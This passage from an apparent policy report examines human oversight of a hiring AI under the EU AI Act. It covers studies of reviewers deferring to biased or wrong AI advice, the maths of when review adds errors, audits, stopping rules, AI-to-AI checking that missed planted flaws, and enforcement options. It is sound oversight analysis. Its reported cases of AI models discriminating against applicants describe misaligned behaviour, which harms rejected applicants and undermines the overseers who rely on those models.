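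Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

Yet the participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers paid them according to how their chosen applicant performed, so most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Although the professionals ignored the advice often enough to lose its benefits, they still followed it enough to pass its discrimination on to applicants.

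This is evidence against the idea that a warning is enough to make overseers careful, since the participants had a warning and could see the weight on gender. Every group got the warning, though, so discrimination might have been worse without it. The task was also artificial, and the models were much simpler than the one that scored Ana. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had turned out well and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

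An American experiment found much stronger deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied 528 people who picked candidates with the help of simulated language models, some of which favoured white or non-white applicants. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose both groups equally often with no AI or a neutral one. With a severely biased AI, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

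People followed advice more closely in one experiment than in the other, perhaps because the European participants saw grades for pairs of applicants and were paid for their choices. Reviewers did not remove the AI's bias in either experiment.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

In both hiring experiments, the right candidate was hard to identify. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, avoided this problem by using questions with correct answers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for that assistance. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across participants.

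| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot clearly helped. But caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, although copying its suggestions would have made almost all of them right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It was worst on hard questions, where caseworkers scored only 65% even when all the suggestions were correct.

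They also missed many wrong suggestions. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a chatbot, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which at least three quarters of the control group answered correctly. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on these by about two thirds, so people followed them on questions they probably could have answered correctly on their own.

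The likely reason is that caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was. Even after dozens of questions, their tendency to agree with it did not change significantly with its quality. Feedback on their answers would have helped them learn, but they received none.

The test was harder than daily work, since caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled real situations, and 37% failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those participants because distraction is also part of the job. Ana's recruiter, with 1,000 applications to read, would probably be distracted too.

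Evidence from real decisions is rarer. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions between child welfare caseworkers and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This is a different failure from blind deference, since a reviewer may pay attention to a score of 95 or 10 but not know what to do with a 61.

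### Did explanations help the reviewers?

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, even though explanations give reviewers something to check. Those explanations were often numbers or highlighted features, and a language model's fluent paragraph could work differently.

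*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how well people judge a model's answers when shown different kinds of explanation. The participants were high-school graduates, who were given difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian university entrance exam. They knew enough to read an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it.

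The following rates can be worked out from the accuracy figures in the paper:

| What participants saw | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 39% | 47% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 24% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 35% | 48% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 32% | 53% | 60% |

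Seeing the full reasoning or an argument for the answer led people to accept more right answers, but also slightly more wrong ones. These explanations therefore did not help with an overseer's task of catching wrong answers. Only seeing arguments both for and against the answer clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that they increase "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures do not support the second claim. False trust was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw only the answer, and between 41% and 44% in the others. The differences between groups are also small. The arguments for and against improved accuracy by about 13 judgements out of 192. The safest conclusion is that explanations raised acceptance more than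 they improved people's ability to spot mistakes.

Other work mostly agrees, with some exceptions:

- *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which explanations increased reliance without improving joint decisions. Access to sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust when the sources gave weak support.
- *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that set out the evidence for each claim in an AI's answer. It lowered participants' trust in the model by 0.44 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. A reviewer can therefore say that she distrusts a system and go on using it as before.
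- In an opinion piece, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They also mention successes, such as child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice.

This suggests replacing the paragraph on the recruiter's screen with two side by side, one giving the best case for inviting Ana and the other the best case against. The recruiter might then look at Ana's CV again. Neither paragraph would have to describe how the model reached 61, since both would only point to things the recruiter could check.

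### Twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) offers no legal interpretation, but it lists twelve common assumptions that it considers too optimistic. Two concern the technology:

- The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected.
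- It will hand over to a person when a case is unusual.

Seven concern the way people and systems work together:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- The overseer has real authority to decide.
- People and machines do better together.
- The overseer has working means to override the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
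- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The last three are about the overseer, who supposedly knows what to do, is able to do it, and has the right intentions.

The list is more a warning than a set of findings, and some of the examples behind it are single incidents. But several describe organisations that formally had a human overseer. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, while management set targets for the number of notices. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers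 accepted its recommendation in 95% of cases.

That 95% figure is ambiguous, as the EDPS recognises, because officers might agree with a good system for good reasons. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, similarly points out that if a log records only approvals and rejections, nobody can tell a careful reviewer from one who approved everything without looking.

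The difference would show if reviewers recorded their own judgement before seeing the system's, as the EDPS suggests and some radiologists already do. If Ana's recruiter had to write "invite" or "reject" before the score appeared, the employer could count how often the recruiter changed her mind and in which direction. Neither would need to understand the model, but the recruiter would have to read each application.

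### When review adds errors

Even a reviewer who reads everything can make the results worse. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer reverses 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She corrects 15 of the 50 errors but turns 95 of the 950 right outputs into wrong ones. The number of errors rises from 50 to 130.

The figures are invented, and they describe someone with some skill, since she is three times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. The trouble is that there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reverses, and *r* the share of right outputs that she reverses. Out of *N* outputs, she corrects *N·e·w* errors and creates *N·(1 − e)·r*. Review reduces the number of errors only if

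e·w > (1 − e)·r, which means w/r > (1 − e)/e.

| Wrong outputs | Ratio w/r needed | Most right outputs she may reverse if she catches 30% of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| 44% | 1.3 | 24% |

If a system has an error rate of 5%, it gets 50 of every 1,000 outputs wrong. A reviewer who reverses 10% of the right outputs would add 95 errors, more than she could remove even by catching all 50. As systems improve, it gets harder for a reviewer to correct more errors than she introduces, so a reviewer who was once useful can become harmful.

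The last row is plausible. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Ho, 2026) cites estimates that 44% of refusals of US food assistance are wrong. If a system were wrong that often, even a mediocre reviewer would improve on it.

Review by the people in these experiments would mostly fail to reduce errors when the system is rarely wrong. In Palod and colleagues' study, people were 1.2 to 1.9 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, depending on what they saw, so review would reduce errors only if at least 35% to 46% of the answers were wrong. The researchers deliberately chose people who could not check the answers. On the 35 questions where wrong suggestions occurred, Gosciak's caseworkers reached the right answer after 18.5% of wrong suggestions and abandoned about 27% of right ones, a ratio of about 0.7, although these questions were harder than average.

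#### What the calculation assumes

Above all, it assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If correcting an error does *k* times as much good as creating one does harm, the required ratio falls to (1 − e)/(k·e). With *k* = 10 and a 5% error rate, it is 1.9, so the reviewer with a ratio of 3 now does more good than harm. A wrongful rejection makes Ana lose the chance of a job, while a wrongful invitation takes perhaps an hour of the employer's time. For her, a recruiter who reads the rejected applications and is only allowed to reverse rejections is well worth having. The employer, which pays for the recruiter's time, may weigh the errors differently. If it has a fixed number of interviews, each applicant rescued by mistake also takes a place from somebody else.

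The calculation makes other assumptions too:

- Each output is either right or wrong, and somebody could in principle find out which. Two good recruiters might disagree about Ana.
- Reversing a wrong output makes it right. This holds for a yes or no, but not for a score or a multiple-choice question, where the reviewer can replace one mistake with another.
- The reviewer's skill does not depend on how common errors are. It probably does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) refers to the "low-prevalence effect" in visual search, where people miss targets more often when targets are rare. If so, *w* falls just as the required ratio rises.
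- Only the number of errors matters. People may also value having a person consider their case, and a reviewer's objections can help the provider to improve the system.

The comparison is also with the system's output left unchanged. Where a person would otherwise make every decision without AI, the person and the system together may still do better than that person alone, even if they do worse than the system alone.

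#### How to raise the ratio

A reviewer does much better if she reverses outputs only for reasons she can verify. Suppose the recruiter ignores her general impression and checks only whether the software got the facts in each CV right. If she catches 80% of the wrong outputs this way and reverses 1% of the right ones, she corrects 40 errors and creates about 10, so the total falls from 50 to about 20. This check only catches factual mistakes. She could find a missed certificate, but the check would not reveal that the model had read a CV correctly and judged it unfairly.

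The employer could also require two reviewers to agree before reversing anything. If they judged independently, two reviewers with the rates above would both reverse 9% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones. That squares the ratio to 9, which is still not enough at a 5% error rate. Three reviewers would reach a ratio of 27, which is enough, but they would correct only one or two of the 50 errors. Reviewers share assumptions, so the actual gains would be smaller.

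The Spanish AI agency advises that a person should usually validate each high-risk action in advance. This is reasonable for a surgical robot. But if people reviewed 1,000 scores from a fairly accurate system this way, more people could end up with a wrong result, unless the reviewers had better evidence than the system's own output.

### Checks that do not require following each case

People can oversee a system without an explanation of why the model gave a particular score, by reviewing many cases together or deciding in advance when someone should step in. None of these methods covers all five abilities in Article 14(4): knowing the system's limits and spotting anomalies (a), being aware of over-reliance (b), interpreting the output (c), overriding it (d) and stopping the system (e).

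#### Random audits

The employer could have someone carefully read 100 of the 950 rejected applications, chosen at random and with the scores hidden, instead of skimming all of them. Skimming all 950 at two minutes each would take about 32 hours, while reading 100 at 15 minutes each would take 25. If five of the 100 turn out to be wrongful rejections, the true rate among all 950 is probably between about 2% and 11%. A hurried review of all 950 would not give the employer even this rough estimate.

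An audit is a good way to satisfy (a), and it helps with (b) because the recruiter learns how often the software is wrong. It also supports the modest reading of (c), since it shows what a score of 61 tends to mean. It does little for (d). The auditor can correct the five wrongful rejections in the sample, but about 42 more would remain among the 850 applications that nobody read, and Ana had roughly a one in ten chance of being in the sample.

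The EDPS has the same reservations about sampling, which usually happens after the decision, so people outside the sample may never get redress. It recommends that samples represent different groups, that organisations check more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and that they use the results to improve the system and the training. It also wants outside auditors to examine the overseers, including how often they simply agree with the system.

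Planted cases test overseers better than logs do. The EDPS gives the example of airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The Spanish agency's forced errors use the same idea in a test environment, but an employer could also plant errors in the real queue of applications, as long as it removed them before sending out invitations. Reviewers would then encounter errors more often, which may also keep them alert.

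#### Error rates by group

Auditors can compare how often the system wrongly rejects women and men, or older and younger applicants. An overseer can use the comparison for (a), and it may also help them decide when to use (d) for a whole group, for example by rereading every rejected application from people with career gaps.

Auditors need a large sample to detect whether the software wrongly rejects women more often than men. Suppose a careful reader would have invited 8% of the women it rejects and 4% of the men. In an audit of 50 rejected women and 50 rejected men, auditors would expect to find four wrongful rejections among the women and two among the men, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need to read about 550 rejected applications from each group. Few employers have that many for one vacancy.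 The specialist company that provides the software does if its customers share their results, so it should be mainly responsible for this check.

Comparing selection rates is easier, because nobody has to judge who deserved an interview, but a difference in those rates is weaker evidence of a mistake. Employers often lack data on ethnic origin or disability, and data protection law restricts collecting it.

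A group's error rate is not enough to show whether the software made a mistake in one person's case. If the software wrongly rejects women twice as often as men, Ana has good reason to ask for her application to be rerun with details changed, but she still doesn't know whether she is one of the women affected. Even if the rates for women and men are equal, the software might still penalise women who took time off to care for a child.

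#### Alarms for unusual cases

Software can also direct the reviewer to cases the AI system is more likely to get wrong, such as CVs in an unfamiliar format or applications whose score varies a lot when the model runs several times. Errors are then more common among the cases she reads, which makes it easier for her to correct more errors than she creates. The reviewer with a ratio of 3 does so only if more than 25% of the outputs she sees are wrong. If an alarm selects 100 outputs and 20 are wrong, she corrects 6 errors and creates 8. If 30 are wrong, she corrects 9 and creates 7.

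How easily people can single out a system's errors may matter more than its overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A plausible reason is that the second system's errors were easier to single out.

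Alarms fit (a) closely, since it mentions detecting anomalies, and they give the overseer an occasion to use (d). But the EDPS warns that systems often do not recognise the limits of their abilities, and hand over a case only if someone has designed them to. Alarms also miss confident mistakes. Ana's CV is ordinary, a two-year gap is common, and her score of 61 is 13 points below the cut-off, so a rule that flagged scores within 5 points of the cut-off would have missed her. Her score was also stable across runs, and if the model consistently penalises career gaps, nothing about her case looks unusual.

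#### Stopping rules

Being able to stop the system, as (e) requires, is of little use if the recruiter never dares to do it. An employer can decide in advance when to stop it, for instance by suspending all automatic rejections if at least 10 of 100 randomly chosen ones turn out to be wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, this rule would stop the system by chance about 3% of the time. At 15%, it would do so about 94% of the time, and at 10%, about half the time. An employer that considers 10% unacceptable would therefore need a lower threshold or a larger sample.

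A rule like this protects the recruiter from the pressure that the Polish advisers and the Robodebt staff faced, because management has to overrule its own policy to keep the system running. The rule could also cover events such as a change of model, which could automatically suspend rejections until someone has repeated the audit. That would deal with updates that the developer makes without much notice.

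Under this rule, the software stays in use as long as its error rate is below the threshold. With a 5% error rate among 950 rejections, it would wrongly reject about 47 people. Switching it off would not undo earlier decisions, including Ana's, so the employer should also decide in advance whose applications it would read again.

#### Other AI systems as checkers

Finally, the employer could have a second model check the first. The second model could read all 1,000 applications, which no recruiter will do properly. But the break-even condition applies to it too, and if it reverses too many correct scores, it will add errors faster than a tired recruiter would.

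Recent tests of AI checkers are not encouraging. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of research proposals in which one proposal had a single planted flaw. The models missed many flaws, and their answers depended on the order of the proposals. They also favoured specific and conventional proposals, even when those features carried the flaw. A similar weakness in recruitment might reward polished CVs, although the test did not cover this. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts and judged them unsuitable for scoring or screening, but useful for writing comments under human oversight. The paper suggests that a mix of models might do better than one.

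Information about the first system also affects how well the checker catches errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the researchers told them that only 3% did, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and the wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of all cases. When they had the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through. The same paper cites work in which removing misleading information restored an AI reviewer's ability to find errors, while warning the reviewer to ignore it did not. The specialist company should therefore hide the first model's score and reasons from the checker.

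Limiting when an AI checker can overrule has had mixed results. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compared AI reviewers that could overrule freely with ones that could do so only with evidence, across 96 planning tasks. The limit raised the share of best possible answers by 6.3 percentage points with one small model and lowered it by 2.1 with another. Letting the checker flag disagreements for the recruiter, as another kind of alarm, would be safer than letting it overrule.

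An AI checker can contribute to (a), but it cannot replace the overseer, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. It can also increase automation bias, since a recruiter who sees two models agree has even less reason to open the file. That agreement may mean little, because two models can easily share a bias. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested on résumés leaned the same way on race and gender. If the first model and the checker both mark Ana down for her career gap, the checker's score will look like independent confirmation.

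## What happens if the explanation is empty or the oversight exists only on paper?

Suppose Ana asks for an explanation and the employer replies, "We use AI tools to support our recruiters, who make all final decisions." That reply breaches Article 86 even on the narrow reading. She can complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act, a data protection authority or an equality body, or she can go to court. None of them can find out everything that produced her score of 61, but some can have the software tested and others can order the employer to answer.

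### A complaint under the AI Act

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A trade union could complain about the employer without waiting for Ana. The right has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*. BEUC wants official guidelines to set out a process in which people ask for an explanation first, then complain if the answer suggests a breach. If the answer is empty, Ana can report that, but she has little else to put in a complaint.

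The complaint works more like a tip than a legal claim. The authority must take it into account and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and does not entitle Ana to a decision.

The authority can, however, obtain evidence that she cannot. In the amended Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, it has several sources:

- **The employer.** The Act extends the EU's general market surveillance powers to deployers, so the authority can demand documents and inspect premises. The logs would show whether anyone opened Ana's file.
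- **The specialist company.** The authority gets full access to the documentation and to the data used to develop the system. It can see the source code only if it needs it to assess conformity and other checks have failed.
- **The model's developer.** If the authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

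Under the general rules, authorities may also acquire a product under a cover identity and test it. An authority could buy the recruitment software this way and submit pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap.

The authority's orders mostly concern the system. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The authority can also demand changes to a compliant system that is still a risk, and it can reclassify a system whose provider wrongly claimed an exemption.

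Such orders would help future applicants more than Ana. The authority probably could not use these powers to make the employer answer her, because corrective action is meant to bring *the AI system* into compliance, and an uninformative letter is not a defect in that system. National law might give the authority that power.

### What an equality body can obtain

Article 77 gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, access to documentation on Annex III systems. Originally, such a body could request the documentation directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended text, it sends its request to that authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documentation from the provider or deployer.

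This has advantages for an equality body with no technical staff. The request can now cover "any information or documentation", and the article no longer mentions only Annex III systems. But the body now depends on another authority, which may be slow or may not exist yet. According to recital 36 of the Omnibus, these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, though how much that helps depends on the country.

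An older power is the most useful one in a case like Ana's. If the documents do not show whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of the system, which the authority must do within a reasonable time. The two bodies could run the same applications with and without a career gap, or compare results for women and men across far more applications than one employer receives.

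Ana may not see the results. Both bodies must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and Article 77 does not require them to share their findings with the person concerned.

### Data protection authorities and courts

The GDPR gives Ana stronger rights as a complainant. If the data protection authority does not tell her within three months how her complaint is progressing, she can take it to court. The authority can demand all the information it needs from the employer and order the employer to comply with her request. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the employer would then have to explain the procedure it actually used to reach the result.

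Where the GDPR allows a decision based solely on automated processing, she can usually also demand that a human review it. This may help her more than an explanation, because somebody would then have to read her application. If the GDPR did not allow the decision, the authority could order the employer to stop making decisions this way.

A discrimination claim would go to a national court, which can award compensation. Ana would first have to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer would then have to prove there was none. For example, if the software penalises career gaps and women have more of them, the employer would need a good justification for the penalty.

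Two older judgments of the Court of Justice suggest that withholding information or using an opaque system can count against an employer. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired somebody else, but that a court could treat a refusal to give any information as one sign of discrimination. In *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), where employees could not understand the pay system, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory once a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees.

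If courts applied *Danfoss* to recruitment, an employer could not defend itself by saying that nobody knows how the model scores people. Ana would still need figures for many applicants. She does not have them, but an equality body might obtain them.

She could also sue the employer to get the explanation, since an EU regulation can give people rights that national courts must enforce. BEUC cites *Ligue des droits humains* (C-333/22), in which the Court held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. The AI Act does not say what compensation, if any, she would get for an empty reply, and a lawsuit over one missed interview may cost more than she could win.

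Customers of a bank or insurer can also turn to a consumer organisation. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that these organisations can enforce through collective actions, and the Omnibus made that article apply from 27 July 2026. Job applicants probably do not count as consumers for this purpose.

### Is there a €15 million fine for a useless explanation?

The text of the AI Act does not support a fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching Article 86, although that is the Act's usual maximum penalty for breaking the high-risk rules. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the official consolidated version of Article 99, where paragraph 4 sets that maximum for a list of provisions that includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 86.

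| Breach | Rule on penalties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The employer never tells Ana that it uses the system on her (Article 26) | Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| The employer appoints an overseer without the necessary competence or authority (Article 26) | Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% |
| The specialist company sells software that nobody can effectively oversee (Article 14, through Article 16) | Article 99(4) | €15 million or 3% |
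| The employer sends Ana an empty explanation or none (Article 86) | Article 99(1) | Set by each member state |
| The employer gives a national authority misleading information | Article 99(5) | €7.5 million or 1% |
| The employer ignores her access request under the GDPR | GDPR, Article 83(5) | €20 million or 4% |

Failing to mention the software can therefore cost an employer more than refusing to explain it. Similarly, Article 99(5) covers false statements to authorities but not to Ana. If the employer falsely tells her that a recruiter assessed her application, only national rules apply. If it repeats this to the authority, it risks the fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

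Breaches of Article 86 should carry penalties, because Article 99(1) requires member states to lay them down for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators". The penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but they can be warnings or non-monetary measures as well as fines, so one country could fine the employer heavily for a breach that leads only to a warning in another. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, which matters for people refused benefits by one.

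Even where Article 99(4) applies, its fines are maximums. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could face up to €60 million. The Omnibus extended the lower limit for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-cap" companies, which according to the Future of Privacy Forum have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of no more than €150 million. Their limit is therefore at most €4.5 million. When setting a fine, authorities consider, among other things, how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional and what the company did to reduce the harm. Rereading the 950 rejected applications would probably count in the employer's favour.

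An authority might still act against a refusal to explain under Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions set out how the employer must answer applicants' requests, ignoring them could fall under Article 99(4).

### When the AI Office is in charge

The Omnibus created an exception to these penalty rules. Under the new Article 75c(4), the AI Office can impose fines up to the limits in Article 99(4) for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed". That includes Article 86, but only for operators the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1).

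The AI Office supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, and systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines. The first category has exceptions, including systems related to regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. In both categories, the AI Office is responsible for a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

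Ana's employer is outside this regime because it bought its software from another company. If a model developer built a recruitment tool on its own model, used it to hire staff and sent a rejected applicant the same empty reply, the AI Office could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. If Ana's employer bought that tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool's provider and a national authority would supervise the employer, so one complaint about a bad rejection could involve both.

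It seems odd that the penalty for the same letter depends on who made the model. The legislators may have wanted to give the AI Office a complete set of powers without reopening the list for everyone else, but the recitals do not explain the difference.

The AI Office can also inspect companies' premises, order them to explain their systems and retain relevant data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they comply. A retention order would help in Ana's case, since the employer might otherwise delete its logs after six months. If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate, it has four months to say whether it will.

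### Oversight that nobody outside the company has checked

No outside body checks the design of most Annex III systems before sale, because outside assessment currently applies only to the biometric ones (Recital 43 of the Omnibus). The specialist company will therefore assess its own software against Article 14, declare that it conforms and put the CE mark on it. If the override button is hard to find, or nobody has tested whether recruiters use it, an authority may learn this only after thousands of rejections.

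Independent assessment would catch some of these faults, but not the batch rejection, which is visible only when the system is in use. An assessor could approve a well-designed screen without knowing that a customer would give one recruiter 1,000 applications.

The Act relies partly on the provider to notice such problems afterwards. The provider must collect data on how its system performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Discrimination by recruitment software could count as a serious incident, and the market surveillance authority would then have to inform the equality body.

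A single unexplained score will rarely lead to such a report. The provider has to report only if it finds a causal link between the system and the breach, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and with a general-purpose model it usually needs tests to establish either. A company that does not look for discrimination will seldom become aware of it. The Commission consulted on draft guidance about serious incidents in September 2025, but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026.

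### Enforcement by October 2026

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. After the Omnibus appeared in July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of a single point of contact, the authority that represents a country in matters under the Act. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally, and the other 19 member states had not. Some of those 19 may have appointed an authority without notifying the Commission, or may have notified it since.

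No authority can yet have penalised an Annex III provider for breaching Article 14, because the article does not apply to those systems until December 2027. Article 86 had been in force for barely two months by early October, even if it started in August. The court case to watch is the request for a ruling in *Yettel Bulgaria*, mentioned earlier.

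## Should a system that nobody can follow be kept out of these decisions?

On the narrow reading, an employer could comply with both articles and still reject people like Ana for reasons nobody knows. Some writers would keep such software out of serious decisions. Others would allow it if somebody is responsible for the results. A third group thinks that duties to oversee and explain make bad systems look acceptable. Some people who work on the safety of advanced AI think the two articles address the wrong problem.

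### Exclusion

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for keeping opaque models out of these decisions. She argues that organisations should use models people can understand from the start, instead of explaining a "black box" afterwards. A black box is a model too complicated for anyone to understand, or one its owner keeps secret.

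Her first argument is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If a simpler explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and Ana could not tell whether her case was one of them.

An explanation can also predict a model's results correctly and still be wrong about how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, the secret US tool for predicting reoffending. The imitation relied on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through factors linked to it, such as age and criminal history.

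Her second argument is that opacity often brings no gain in accuracy. From Florida data, a program called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences;
- the person has more than three earlier offences.

This model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors also lead to mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

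Rudin suggests a partial ban, under which nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She expects resistance, because companies can charge for a secret model but not easily for a model made of three published rules.

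Her case is strongest for data that already comes in meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences, whereas a CV is free text. But one of her projects, which predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, started from messy records that included written repair tickets. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and correcting the data brought larger gains, and the most accurate models were simple. The version of Ana's software with published rules takes a similar approach.

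Rudin's argument about explanations applies less directly to rerunning Ana's application with the gap filled, because the rerun tests the model itself instead of building an imitation of it. Rudin also objects that an explanation can omit so much that it makes no sense of the decision, and the rerun does not answer that objection.

#### Does the Act already contain such a bar?

The Act's text gives some support for keeping such systems out. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight and makes no exception for systems too opaque to oversee. Under Recital 72, as quoted in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". According to Górski, the Court of Justice also acknowledged in *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres* (C-817/19, 2022) that AI can produce decisions whose reasons nobody can trace, which deprives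 people of their right to an effective remedy. It is uncertain how far that reasoning applies to private employers.

The arguments against a general ban are stronger. The Act bans nine practices, and using an opaque model is not among them. The legislators knew that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a result, and they responded by regulating such systems. Article 14(4) requires that human overseers be given the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 86 applies after a decision and does not require a deployer to stop using a system it cannot explain. Its wording does not require an explanation to be faithful to the system, a gap that Rudin had noticed in the GDPR. However, Article 86 does require explanations to be "meaningful", and a false one could hardly be that.

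A literal reading of Article 14 would also rule out much of the machine learning that the Act regulates in detail. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that phrases such as "properly understand" treat oversight as one mind comprehending another, and that no current AI system resembles what the Act describes.

The text supports a narrower ban. If no arrangement lets people oversee the recruitment software effectively, the specialist company may not sell it once Article 14 applies. How strict this ban is depends on what counts as oversight. One item on the checklist by Punzi and colleagues is whether the design keeps a human in control of *individual* decisions. If an authority adopted that test, the batch rejection would fail it.

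#### What if the opaque system is more accurate?

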